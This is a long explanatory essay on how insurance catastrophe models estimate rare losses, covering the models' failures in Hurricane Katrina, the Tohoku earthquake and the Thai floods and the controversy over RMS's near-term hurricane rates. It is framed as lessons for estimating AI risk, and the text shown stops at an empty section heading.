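# Failures and model uncertainty in insurance catastrophe modeling, and their lessons for estimating AI risk

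## How does a catastrophe model estimate losses that have rarely or never happened?

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters, such as hurricanes, earthquakes or floods, and estimates the damage and insured loss from each. Insurers use the results to set premiums, to limit how much property they cover in one place, and to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. Regulators and rating agencies use the same results to judge whether a company could survive a very bad year. Insurers need these models because they have few or no loss records for the disasters most likely to ruin them. People who try to quantify harm from advanced AI face a similar lack of records, so they can learn something from the history of catastrophe models, including the models' errors in Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and in the Tohoku earthquake and Thai floods of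 2011.

Karen Clark founded the first catastrophe modeling company, Applied Insurance Research (later AIR), in 1987. Catastrophe models came into wide use only after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, according to Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). By the mid-2000s, the three widely used models were those of AIR, Risk Management Solutions (RMS) and EQECAT, according to Cleary's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2006).

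### Why past losses are a poor guide

An insurer can price car policies from its own claims because accidents are frequent and mostly independent. An actuary can average several years of losses, adjust for inflation and expect next year to look much the same. The usual methods use five to 25 years of losses, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018). The last major earthquakes in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States, happened in 1811 and 1812, so an insurer that priced earthquake cover there from 25 years of claims would charge almost nothing.

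A longer record of losses is of limited help because the exposure, meaning the location, type and value of the insured property that a disaster could damage, changes over time. *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) gives the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates of the damage from a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion. By those estimates, adjusting the 1906 loss only for inflation would have given a figure too low by a factor of more than six. An average of past losses may also be too high, for example just after a large hurricane.

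Clark broke the loss into parts for which better data existed. Few hurricanes had usable insurance records, but the US weather services had good physical measurements for most of the 113 that made US landfall between 1900 and 1985. Engineers had studied how wind damages buildings, and insurers knew what they currently insured. A model combines these data to calculate what past and imagined storms would cost if they struck now.

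### One simulated hurricane

Clark's original model starts each simulated year by drawing the number of hurricanes that reach land. It draws from a standard probability distribution that Clark fitted to 86 years of records, in which 26 years had no such hurricanes, 29 had one, and only one year had more than four. If the draw is one hurricane, the program then picks a landfall point between Texas and Maine. Some stretches of that coast had no recorded hurricanes, but Clark did not think this meant the chance there was zero. She smoothed the counts across neighboring stretches, so a simulated storm can come ashore where none has been recorded.

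Four more draws determine the storm's central pressure (lower pressure means stronger wind), the distance from its center to its strongest winds, its forward speed, and the angle at which it meets the coast. The model draws each value from a distribution fitted to past storms in that region, with upper and lower limits that meteorologists choose partly by judgment. Modern vendors store the results of such draws in an event set, a fixed catalog of simulated disasters, each with a yearly rate.

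The program then moves the storm inland and calculates the hazard intensity at each site, which is the highest wind speed there. This speed falls with distance from the band of strongest winds and with the hours since landfall. Clark did this by zip code. Current models can work from a street address and account for the local terrain.

A damage function then converts wind speed into damage, as a percentage of the property's value, for a building of a given construction and age. The Academy's monograph uses a hypothetical Florida house with a total of $373,500 of cover for the building, outbuildings, contents and the cost of living elsewhere during repairs. If the damage function gives 10 percent at the simulated wind speed, the estimated damage is $37,350. That figure is a mean. Two similar houses in the same wind can suffer very different amounts of damage, so the model also keeps a measure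 of the spread around the mean.

The last step applies the policy terms. The hypothetical policy has a deductible of 2 percent of the total cover, or $7,470, which the owner pays. The remaining $29,880 is the insured loss, and a reinsurer may owe part of it. The program adds up these amounts for every property in the storm's path, then moves on to the next storm.

Clark simulated 2,000 years in this way for a hypothetical company with about $7.2 billion of insured property. The mean loss was $9 million a year. Many years had no loss, but one in 100 had a loss of more than $118 million, about 13 times the mean.

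### From event table to exceedance curve

The standard outputs of a catastrophe model all follow from a list of events with their rates and losses. A toy version needs only three storms:

| Storm | Yearly rate | Insured loss ($ billion) | Rate × loss ($ billion) | Yearly rate of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

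The average annual loss is the sum of each simulated event's loss multiplied by its yearly rate. Here it is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.05, or $0.23 billion. An insurer that collected this much each year for catastrophes would break even in the long run, but about 92 years in 100 would cost it nothing and the others would cost at least $1 billion each.

A loss of $4 billion or more can come from storm A or storm B, so their rates add up to 0.03 a year, or about once in 33 years. Modelers usually assume that each event arrives at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). The probability of at least one such loss in a year is then 1 − e^(−0.03), or 2.96 percent. For events this rare, the rate and the probability are nearly equal. Repeating the calculation for every size of loss gives the exceedance curve, which shows the yearly probability of a loss at least that large. The return period is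 one divided by that probability. It is an average, so a 1-in-100-year loss still has a 26 percent chance of occurring at least once in any 30 years.

The probable maximum loss (PML) is the loss on the exceedance curve at a chosen return period, often 100 or 250 years. In the toy table, the 100-year PML is $10 billion. The 250-year PML is also $10 billion, but only because the table contains nothing larger than storm A. Despite its name, a PML is not a maximum, because a worse year is always possible.

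Modelers can get the same figures from a long simulation by ranking its years by loss. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals* explains that in a catalog of 10,000 simulated years, the 40th largest loss has a yearly exceedance probability of 40 in 10,000, which makes it the 250-year loss. Modelers can rank the years by their largest single event or by the total of all their events. The two rankings give different curves, so a user has to know which one a quoted PML comes from.

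Unlike average annual losses, the PMLs of separate perils can't be added to get the PML for all of them together. For 100,000 hypothetical Florida houses, the Academy's monograph gives 100-year PMLs of $1,315 million for hurricane wind, $202 million for inland flood, $97 million for storm surge and $37 million for tornadoes and straight-line wind combined. These sum to $1,651 million, but the 100-year PML for all four together is $1,458 million, because the four perils seldom all cause their 100-year losses in the same year.

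### How little a short record can settle

Everything above depends on the yearly rates, and there can be very little evidence for the rates of the largest events. Suppose a region has 100 years of good records that include one great storm. The natural estimate is a rate of 0.01 per year, or a return period of 100 years, but the 95 percent Poisson interval for the return period runs from about 18 years to about 4,000. If the return period were 4,000 years, the expected number of storms per century would be 0.025, and the chance of seeing one or more would be only 2.5 percent. If it were about 18 years, the expected number would be 5.57, and the chance of seeing one or fewer would also be 2.5 percent.

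A record with no such storm constrains the return period even less. At 95 percent confidence, a hundred years without one rules out only return periods shorter than about 33 years and sets no upper limit.

The 113 landfalls in Clark's data are enough to estimate the overall frequency of US hurricanes to within roughly 20 percent, but they leave few storms for estimating storm strength on any one part of the coast. Clark pooled the records over stretches of 400 nautical miles, a length she called "somewhat arbitrary", and the samples for central pressure still ranged from 31 storms down to seven. Longer stretches would have given larger samples, but would have included storms less typical of the place in question. An insurer's 250-year PML depends on the most violent storms in the places where it has the most property, and the historical record for those places often contains only one such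 storm or none.

### Parameter and structural uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers inside a model whose structure one accepts. If the rate of storm A in the toy table came from a single event in a century, the interval just calculated applies to it, and the average annual loss could be anywhere from $0.13 billion to $0.69 billion. Damage functions have the same problem. Fitting one to the claims from Hurricane Andrew, for example, requires deciding which wind speed caused them, and estimates differ. Ten years after the storm, government scientists raised their estimate of its winds at landfall by 20 mph, to 165 mph. Karen Clark & Company's *Thinking Outside the Black Box* (2009) reports that the meteorologist Mark Powell disagreed and put them at about 152 mph, give or take 30.

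Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right mechanisms. Suppose the toy table had left out a fourth event with a rate of 0.004 and a loss of $40 billion. Adding it raises the average annual loss from $0.23 billion to $0.39 billion and the 250-year PML from $10 billion to $40 billion, but leaves the 100-year PML unchanged. Estimating the rates of storms A, B and C more carefully would not have revealed the missing event. The Northridge earthquake, for example, struck Los Angeles in 1994 on a previously unknown fault, and it suggested that hidden faults of the same type might be more common and more destructive than seismologists had believed.

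Running more simulations reduces the noise that comes from drawing a limited number of random storms, but it reduces neither sort of doubt. In Clark's run of 2,000 years, the 100-year loss depended on the 20 worst years. A run of 200,000 years would base it on the 2,000 worst and give a much steadier figure, but that figure would still depend on the assumed rates, limits and damage functions. Clark said in 1986 that confidence in the estimates could be no greater than confidence in the assumptions.

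Gao (2026) reports in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* that modelers still build event sets by expanding a few hundred historical records into tens of thousands of simulated events. Gao proposes generating the events with AI weather models instead, and has tested the first stage over 50 simulated years. This might help with structural uncertainty, since such models can produce links between distant regions that separate regional models leave out. It would do much less to improve estimates of how often the rarest storms occur, because the weather models learned from historical data and the last stage of Gao's design adjusts the simulated frequencies to match the historical climate.

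### Estimates before and after the event

Modelers produce two kinds of estimates that are easy to confuse. An advance estimate gives the yearly probability of a loss of a given size. A post-event estimate gives the loss from a disaster that has just struck, based on its observed path and strength. Post-event estimates don't use the yearly probability, so a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

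The industry made its name with an estimate produced after the event. Shortly after Hurricane Andrew came ashore, AIR faxed its clients a loss figure of $13 billion. The costliest hurricane until then had cost insurers $4 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022). Andrew's final cost was about $15.5 billion. An error of 16 percent was impressive, and it was good evidence that AIR's wind, damage and property figures were roughly right for that storm, but it was not evidence of how often such storms strike. Cleary denied that Andrew had validated the models at all, since they were cruder then, few companies used them, and the claims data lacked detail.

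AIR's model also produced an estimate at the start of the 1992 season that a major hurricane striking Miami would cost more than $30 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Andrew passed south of the city, so that estimate was never tested.

Post-event estimates have a mixed record. When Hurricane Gustav made landfall in 2008, AIR estimated the insured loss at $2 billion to $4.5 billion, RMS at $3 billion to $7 billion and EQECAT at $6 billion to $10 billion. The industry's later tally was $2.1 billion, inside AIR's range and below the other two. For Hurricane Ike, in the same season, the tally of $11.5 billion fell inside all three ranges, though EQECAT's was wide, at $8 billion to $18 billion. These comparisons don't test whether a vendor had the frequency of Gulf hurricanes right, because each estimate was for a storm that had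 already happened.

Insurers can check a post-event loss estimate against claims within months or a few years. The probabilities a model assigns before an event are far harder to check. Clark conceded in 1986 that no actual data existed to compare with her model's loss distribution, and that one could test only the assumptions behind it. Suppose a model gives a loss a return period of 100 years when the true figure is 50. An insurer would need about 900 years of records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

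## What did the models miss in Hurricane Katrina, the Tohoku earthquake and the Thai floods?

Hurricane Katrina and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and Thai floods exposed causes of loss that models had left out and events that they had ruled out. They also showed how little insurers knew about some of the property and businesses they covered.

### Hurricane Katrina

The hurricane models of 2005 mainly calculated wind damage. Some also included storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane's winds push onto land. Insurance Journal reported two weeks after Katrina that AIR's model included surge but left out inland flooding because most insurers did not cover it. When Katrina struck Louisiana and Mississippi on August 29, the levees around New Orleans broke and much of the city flooded.

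As Katrina came ashore, AIR, RMS and EQECAT estimated insured losses of $15 billion to $25 billion. On September 10, RMS raised its estimate to as much as $60 billion. US insured losses are usually measured by Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company ISO that surveys insurers after each catastrophe. Its first figure for Katrina was $34.4 billion, according to ISO (2005). PCS repeated the survey many times, raising the figure by 10.9 percent, then 6.5 percent, then by small amounts, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011). After two years the total was $40.6 billion on 1.7 million claims, according to Claims Journal's *Katrina at Two Years* (2007). The final total of about $41 billion was 1.6 times the top of the vendors' first range and about a third below RMS's upper figure.

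Much of the error for Katrina came from flooding and storm surge. *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025) reports that the models overestimated the strength of the levees and did not fully account for the surge. *Why Don't Catastrophe Models Work?* (Lalonde, 2006), a talk to actuaries, gives AIR's later estimate of flood and surge damage as about $44 billion, about half of it from the flood in New Orleans. AIR assumed that private insurers would pay for 10 percent of this damage, and estimated the total insured loss at $34.0 billion, compared with the PCS figure of $38.1 billion. Assuming 20 percent would have added about $4.4 billion and closed the gap. The estimate therefore depended partly on how adjusters and courts would separate flood damage from wind damage.

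Repairs also cost more than usual, because labor and materials become scarce when a storm damages very many buildings at once. Insurers call this price increase demand surge, and AIR's estimate included 30 percent for it, or nearly $8 billion. Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief research officer, described other causes of inflated claims to ProgramBusiness: owners put off repairs, overwhelmed insurers settled some claims at a higher cost, and political pressure could make insurers pay for losses their policies normally excluded. Many models had not accounted for these effects before Katrina.

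### Bad data or bad models?

Modelers put much of the blame on the data insurers had entered. If an insurer enters half a building's true value, the model calculates half the damage. AIR examined data from companies that together held more than half of the US property market. About 90 percent of them had questionable replacement values, meaning the cost of rebuilding, according to Nacif in *The final blow*. Lalonde reported that nine in ten commercial properties had replacement values below what a standard engineering method produced. More than half of the companies lacked information on construction or use for over a third of their policies.

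Clark called the criticism of the models "partly justified" because their loss estimates for the Gulf region had been too low, especially for certain types of construction. RMS found one such case, in which a roof that officials had rated for a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, came off in Category 2 or 3 winds.

AIR replied that, before the storm, its model had already included losses as large as Katrina's and larger. This doesn't contradict Clark, because a national exceedance curve can include a $40 billion loss from storms that strike Florida and still understate the risk in Mississippi. In a later article, Clark argued that insurers had relied too much on their PMLs and so had missed concentrations of property in places that contributed little to those figures.

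Bad data is a good explanation for many errors by individual insurers, but a weaker explanation for errors in the vendors' first estimates of the whole industry's loss, because vendors make those estimates from their own databases of insured property. Accurate building values also would not have shown that the levees could break.

### The Tohoku earthquake

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami that reached more than 5 kilometers inland. The disaster killed more than 18,000 people and cost insurers about $35 billion, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re's report *Natural catastrophes and man-made disasters in 2011* (Bevere, Enz and colleagues, 2012). The earthquake started on the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate moves under Japan. Official hazard maps had allowed for nothing above magnitude 8.3 there. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases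 about 11 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.3.

*Rethinking the Unthinkable*, by two AIR scientists (Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar, 2011), traced this limit to a heavy reliance on past earthquakes. The official committee had divided the trench into six segments and assumed, with one exception, that each would break separately. Seismologists believe Japan's record of large earthquakes is complete since 1600. It included 78 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more on the trench, but only four of these reached magnitude 8. Most segments had broken more than twice in those 400 years, so the record seemed long enough.

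The 400-year record was too short to rule out several fault segments breaking together. If that happens once in 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has a 67 percent chance of containing no example. The committee's method also made such an earthquake hard to include. In its model, the probability of a rupture rose with the time since the last one, so the committee needed to know when the last one happened and the average interval between them. Nobody knew either for a rupture of several segments.

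Physical evidence of the danger existed before the earthquake. The plates converge by about 8 centimeters a year, or 32 meters in 400 years, and known earthquakes had released only a small part of that movement. Either the plates were also slipping past each other without earthquakes, or they were locked together and building up strain for a much larger one. Several studies of ground movement, many of them using GPS, had found that the plates were at least partly locked, and strongly so off Miyagi, where the 2011 rupture began. The fault slipped as much as 25 to 30 meters in that earthquake.

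Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar write that before the earthquake, the uncertainty seemed too large to justify using this evidence. But leaving it out gave a magnitude 9 earthquake a probability of zero, which was a much stronger claim than the evidence supported. If a modeler had given only a 20 percent weight to the view that the plates were locked, and assumed that locked plates would cause such an earthquake every 1,000 years, the yearly probability would have been 1 in 5,000. This would hardly have changed an insurer's 250-year PML, but the event would have been in the catalog, and insurers could have examined how it would affect them.

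The tsunami was a non-modeled peril, a cause of loss that the model leaves out. AIR stated within days that its Japanese earthquake model did not account for tsunamis, according to PropertyCasualty360. Muir-Wood explained that people had trusted the sea walls, and that modelers had worried mainly about Tokyo Bay, where they expected little danger from tsunamis. He added that the last tsunami of this size had struck 1,100 years earlier. Yet a tsunami in 1896 had killed more than 26,000 people in the same region. Bevere and colleagues point out that scientists and engineers already used tsunami models widely, but insurers had never explicitly built them into their earthquake models.

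Modelers' estimates after the earthquake were much better. AIR's first range, without the tsunami, was $15 billion to $35 billion. On March 24 it published a range of $20 billion to $30 billion that included the tsunami, according to AIR Worldwide's *Tohoku Earthquake* (2011). The tsunami accounted for about a third of this, $8.0 billion to $9.7 billion. RMS's April 11 range was $21 billion to $34 billion, including life insurance.

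Both ranges ended a little below $35 billion, partly because of exchange rates and differences in what each figure covers. AIR's range, for example, left out cars. In July 2011, Japan's financial regulator estimated the loss at about 2.7 trillion yen (Yokota, Kawakami and Horie, 2013, *2011 Thai Floods*). That is within RMS's range in yen (1.75 to 2.83 trillion) and slightly above AIR's (1.5 to 2.5 trillion).

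RMS's total was more accurate than its parts. Its staff compared the estimates with reported losses a year later, in Tabucchi and Grossi, in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response*:

| Type of insurance | RMS estimate, April 2011 ($ billion) | Reported by April 2012 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, excluding the government's share | 4.0–5.5 | 8.0 |
| Cooperatives | 6.5–8.5 | 10.7 |
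| Life | 3.0–8.0 | 2.4 |

All three reported losses fell outside their estimated ranges, two above and one below, so the errors partly canceled out. Modelers could still estimate the total loss fairly well once scientists had measured the shaking and mapped the flooded area. Their failures were misjudging the probability of such an earthquake beforehand and leaving out tsunamis.

### The Thai floods

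In the second half of 2011, floodwater spread slowly down the basin of the Chao Phraya, the river that runs through Bangkok. In October it overwhelmed the defenses of seven industrial estates north of the city. The World Bank estimated the economic damage at $45.7 billion.

Estimates of the insured loss from the Thai floods vary more than those for Katrina or Tohoku. Bevere and colleagues gave $12 billion in early 2012, and *JBA Launches First Flood Model for Thailand* (Lai, 2012) gave $15 billion. AIR Worldwide's *The 2011 Thai Floods Changing the Perception of Risk in Thailand* reports that industry estimates rose from $8–11 billion in December to $15–20 billion by April. Swiss Re's 2026 review, *From peril to system*, gives about $20 billion but does not state whether this is adjusted for inflation.

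Many insurers had no model of flooding in Thailand. The insurance market Lloyd's of London found that the country's flood hazard "had not been modeled", according to Insurance Journal (2012), and Yokota and colleagues write that no major vendor offered a model. However, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter had introduced a flood model for the lower Chao Phraya basin in 2008. It estimated probable maximum losses for commercial and industrial property at return periods of five to 1,000 years, according to Guy Carpenter's *Thailand Flood 2011* (2012). The company judged that the model had given satisfactory results and had correctly shown that the area around Don Mueang airport could flood, but did not publish a comparison of modeled and actual losses. JBA Risk Management launched the first nationwide model in March 2012, five months after the industrial estates flooded.

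The losses were large because so much insured property stood close together on low ground. The seven estates contained more than 800 factories and had about $19.5 billion of insurance cover. Thailand made 43 percent of the world's hard disk drives in 2010. After the Tohoku earthquake, Japanese companies moved more production to Thailand, which raised the exposure just before the flood. The five Japanese insurers hit hardest by the flood paid $4.2 billion in net claims for it, compared with $2.0 billion in commercial claims for Tohoku.

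Some losses came from factories that stayed dry. Toyota's Thai plants did not flood, but the company stopped production there on October 10 because its suppliers could not deliver parts. It estimated that it lost production of 87,000 vehicles in Thailand and 40,000 in Japan in about a month. Nissan's factories did not flood either, but about 120 of its suppliers did. Contingent business interruption insurance covers the income a company loses when damage to a supplier or customer interrupts its business.

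This cover creates accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many policies at once. An insurer can limit how much property it covers on one estate, but it may also insure companies in several countries that all depend on factories there. Yokota and colleagues write that insurers struggled to find out where this exposure was and how large it was. They recommended that policies name the businesses they cover and cap payouts. A Munich Re manager had already told Nacif in 2008 that catastrophe models could not explicitly address contingent business interruption.

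### Unforeseeable or unexamined?

The flood was foreseeable. Officials had recorded the river's yearly peak since 1831 at Ayutthaya, where five of the seven estates stood. From that record, Guy Carpenter estimated return periods of about 100 years for the 1942 flood and 50 years for the 1995 flood. Rainfall totals and the estates' recent history were not good substitutes for this record. Rainfall in the 2011 rainy season was only 24 percent above average, but the river carried 132 percent more water than average past Nakhon Sawan, upstream of the estates.

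After the flood, JBA Risk Management estimated the return period of the direct damage at 43 years, using a hypothetical portfolio based on Thailand's GDP. Its *Are you prepared for the next Thailand flood?* reports industry estimates of 60 to 200 years, which include business interruption. Modelers made these estimates knowing about the flood, so the figures don't show what an insurer would have calculated in 2010. But insurers routinely consider even 200-year losses for hurricanes and earthquakes, and a 43-year loss has a 21 percent chance of occurring in any decade.

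Insurers had only weak evidence that the industrial estates were safe from flooding. None of the estates had flooded in the previous 40 years, and their dykes had held in 1995, but a 43-year event has a 39 percent chance of not occurring in 40 years. Adityam Krovvidi, who led catastrophe modeling in Asia for the broker Aon Benfield, denied that the flood was a "Black Swan" and said that the industry had been "fooled by historical experience".

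The size of the insured loss was harder to foresee. Insurers would have needed to estimate how the dykes might fail and to know which clients depended on which suppliers. They could have collected much of this information, though, so most of the loss is also better described as "unexamined".

### What was repaired and what recurred

Modelers fixed many of the specific gaps. According to Swiss Re's 2026 review, current models include tsunamis and allow several parts of a fault to break at once. Japan's official hazard model now allows earthquakes of up to magnitude 9.2 on two other offshore faults. Ten years after the Tohoku earthquake, Verisk, AIR's parent company, reported that the data had also revealed an error that overstated risk. Earlier equations assumed that shaking keeps increasing with magnitude, but it levels off in the largest earthquakes. Correcting this lowered the estimated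 risk of extreme losses in Verisk's updated model, so adding a missing event does not always raise the final estimate.

Other fixes were slow or incomplete. RMS released its flood models for Southeast Asia only after further floods there in 2021 and 2022, according to Bernet's *RMS launches new probabilistic flood models to simplify flood risk management*. Clark told Naik in 2025 that the poor quality of insurers' data on commercial property was still "astounding". She suggested that insurers might not hurry to improve the data because higher property values would probably mean higher premiums.

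Part of Katrina's lesson applied again in 2024, when Hurricane Helene caused severe flooding and landslides far inland, including around Asheville, in the mountains of North Carolina. According to the insurance broker Jencap, traditional models had concentrated on the coast and underestimated this danger. Many homeowners had no flood insurance because they lived outside the official flood zones. Clark described a circular problem in which insurers won't offer flood cover without good models to price it, and where the danger is high, the cover is too expensive for many people. The problem was partly a failure to use available models, since US inland flood models existed by 2018.

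Swiss Re argues that disasters such as Tohoku and the Thai floods were not modeling failures, because every model has boundaries. This is a reasonable defense of modelers who state those boundaries clearly, but it helps insurers less, because they must pay for a covered loss whether or not their model includes its cause.

### Types of failure

For most of these gaps, some evidence was available before the disaster.

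| Type of failure | Example | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mechanism | Models of Japanese earthquakes left out tsunamis | The 1896 tsunami in the same region |
| Wrong upper bound | Hazard maps limited earthquakes on the Japan Trench to magnitude 8.3 | GPS measurements of locked plates |
| No model | No major vendor modeled Thai floods | River levels since 1831 |
| Bad exposure data | Insurers undervalued commercial buildings before Katrina | Standard engineering estimates of rebuilding costs |
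| Hidden dependency | Companies claimed for lost income when their Thai suppliers flooded | Companies' own records of their suppliers |

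## Why did hurricane loss estimates swing in 2006 and 2011, and what did Karen Clark propose instead?

In 2006, RMS changed its assumptions about the hurricanes that would strike over the next five years, which raised its estimates of US hurricane losses by about 40 percent. In 2011, version 11 of its model raised the industry's 100-year loss by about another 50 percent, and new storm rates caused more than half of that increase. Karen Clark argued that such swings reflected a lack of data more than new knowledge. In 2012 her firm, Karen Clark & Company (KCC), began selling a method that keeps the storms fixed.

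### The Bermuda panel

Until 2005, modelers based their storm rates on the whole record since about 1900. The 2004 and 2005 seasons then cost insurers more than $80 billion. According to Gray (2021), in *Hazardous simulations*, some meteorologists had already argued that Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls over decades, and that the active period then under way would last another 10 to 40 years. If they were right, the long-term average was too low for the years ahead.

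In October 2005, RMS gathered four hurricane and climate scientists in a Bermuda hotel room. It asked them how many hurricanes would form from 2006 to 2010, how many would reach land, how many would hit the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. In *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, an investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune, St. John (2010) reports that the four gave different estimates, all above the historical average. RMS averaged them, which raised its estimated rate of major hurricanes (Category 3 or stronger) striking the United States from 0.63 a year to 0.90.

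One of the four, Jim Elsner, later said, "We were just winging it." He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go as well, because his research suggested a shift north toward the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

The new rates raised estimated average annual losses by 40 percent nationwide and by nearly 50 percent in Florida, the Gulf and the Southeast, according to Clark's article for the Society of Actuaries (2009). AIR and EQECAT released near-term models too. AIR's first version also raised loss estimates by 40 percent, but a year later AIR stopped forecasting sea temperatures and cut the increase to 16 percent.

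The rating agency A.M. Best began using RMS's near-term model to test insurers' finances, and by that test the industry needed another $82 billion. In Florida, RMS withdrew the model in 2007 after learning that the state modeling commission's reviewers planned to reject it. Premiums rose steeply, though *Risk modellers take flak* (Loney, 2010) points out that Katrina had depleted insurers' capital and would have raised prices anyway.

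### Did the design fix the answer?

RMS later changed its procedure. In 2008 it asked seven experts to each divide 30 chips among 39 statistical models of hurricane activity, and used their choices to weight the models. Roger Pielke Jr., an environmental science professor who sat on this panel, objected that the method was "biased and pre-determined". He replaced the experts with a random number generator and got nearly the same result.

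This can happen because a weighted average of many models stays close to the middle of the range unless the experts favor the same few. If most of the models give rates above the historical average, the weighted average will be too. RMS said the experts could have chosen the long-term average, but Pielke recalled that RMS had "strongly encouraged" them not to.

Pielke's test is good evidence that the experts added little, but it doesn't show that the resulting rate was wrong, because the 39 models might have been a fair sample of the science. His objection applies less directly to the Bermuda meeting, where the scientists supplied their own numbers. The concern there is how RMS chose the scientists, since St. John reports that all four already believed hurricane activity was rising.

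RMS replied that it had worked with 17 experts over several years, had kept them at a distance from the commercial consequences, and gained nothing by overstating risk. In Pielke (2007), *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*, RMS's Robert Muir-Wood added that the estimate had "scarcely changed" over three years despite different models and experts. This consistency is weak support for the estimate, because models that shared an upward bias would also produce it.

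The 2008 panel lowered the estimated rate of major hurricanes from 0.9 to 0.8 a year, which removed more than a third of the increase over the long-term average. A broker told St. John that many insurers "set aside" this reduction, although they had quickly adopted the earlier increase.

### Clark's scorecard

Clark compared the near-term models with what happened in the first three years. The vendors had not published how many landfalls they predicted, so she derived the numbers by raising the long-term averages by each vendor's percentage increase in losses.

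| 2006–2008 | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricane landfalls | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses ($ billion) | 30 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42 | 13.3 |

The loss figures are weak evidence of which rate was better. The long-term average was also more than twice the actual loss, and one more storm like Katrina would have pushed the total above every prediction.

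Landfalls are a better test because no single storm dominates the count. If hurricanes arrive at random, the probability of exactly four landfalls is higher under the long-term rate than under RMS's by a factor of (5.1/7.2)⁴ × e^(7.2−5.1), or about 2.1. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should therefore have favored the long-term rate by only about two to one. Even this slightly overstates the evidence for Clark's side, because part of RMS's increase came from stronger storms, not more of them. Pielke's *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* gives RMS's actual forecast as 2.1 landfalls a year, against a long-term rate of 1.5. With those figures, the ratio is about 1.6 to one.

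No hurricane struck the United States in 2009 or 2010, which strengthened Clark's case. Over the full five years, Pielke's figures favor the long-term rate over RMS's by about five to one. The chance of four or fewer landfalls was about 2 percent under RMS's rate and 13 percent under the long-term rate.

All three vendors replied to Clark's five-year review, PropertyCasualty360 reported. RMS said that she had confused a probability with a forecast, and that its rate described the average over many five-year periods. But the number of landfalls in one five-year period is still evidence about the rate, because a rate of 2.1 a year makes some totals much less likely than others, even though it doesn't mean there will be exactly 10 or 11.

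David Smith of EQECAT replied that the result depends on the start date. Hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, compared with $12 billion to $13 billion in the models. Smith was right that a few years of losses prove little. But the near-term models were a response to the 2004 and 2005 seasons, so those seasons can't also be used to test them.

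It would take about 30 years of data to distinguish a rate of 2.1 landfalls a year from a rate of 1.5, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Pielke likewise concluded that nobody could demonstrate skill at such forecasts for several decades. RMS reviewed its five-year forecast every year, so it could replace each forecast long before anyone could test it properly.

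### What changed in version 11

RMS released version 11 in February 2011. It had last updated its wind model in 2003 and its damage functions in 2006. The new version changed four main parts of the model:

- **Inland winds.** The old model weakened every storm according to the time since landfall. Few storms had good inland measurements, so RMS simulated more than 1,000 years of landfalls with a weather model and found that some storms stay strong much farther inland.
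- **Vulnerability.** After Hurricane Ike in 2008, RMS collected more than $2 billion of detailed claims from Texas and Louisiana. Kistler (2011), in *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*, reports that roofs and outer walls had failed at lower wind speeds than engineers had predicted.
- **Storm surge.** The old model calculated surge from a storm's strength at landfall. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by then but still brought the surge of a Category 5 storm, so the new model followed the water throughout the storm's life.
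- **Storm rates.** RMS dropped its expert panels and weighted its statistical models by how well they reproduced the previous 50 years. Its near-term rate for major hurricanes was now 39 percent above the long-term rate, up from 22 percent in the previous version.

The last change, the near-term rates, had the largest effect. A presentation by Liberty Mutual Reinsurance, *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues*, puts the rise in the industry's 100-year loss at 51 percent. Its pie chart splits the rise into shares of 59, 26 and 15 percent, but it is not entirely clear which label belongs to which share. Lloyd's *External Catastrophe Model Validation* (2012) confirms that the near-term rates caused about 59 percent of the rise and ranks surge second. The near-term rates therefore added about 30 percentage points, surge about 13, and wind and vulnerability together about 8.

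When Muir-Wood publicly defended version 11, he emphasized that RMS had ten times as much wind data as before and $18 billion of claims to analyze. He did not mention the near-term rates. The wind and claims data were the best-supported part of the update, but they account for little of the rise in the industry's 100-year loss.

The new weighting method addressed the complaint about expert panels, but a good fit to 50 years of storms is weak evidence that a model can predict the next five years. Pielke illustrated this problem with a correlation of 0.33 between the number of goals in England's FA Cup final and the damage in the following hurricane season.

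AIR's near-term rates were much lower than RMS's, even though both companies started from the same historical storms. For major hurricanes striking eastern Florida, RMS's near-term rate was 61 percent above its long-term rate, and AIR's was 13 percent above. For the Gulf, the increases were 33 and 10 percent.

### How large was the increase?

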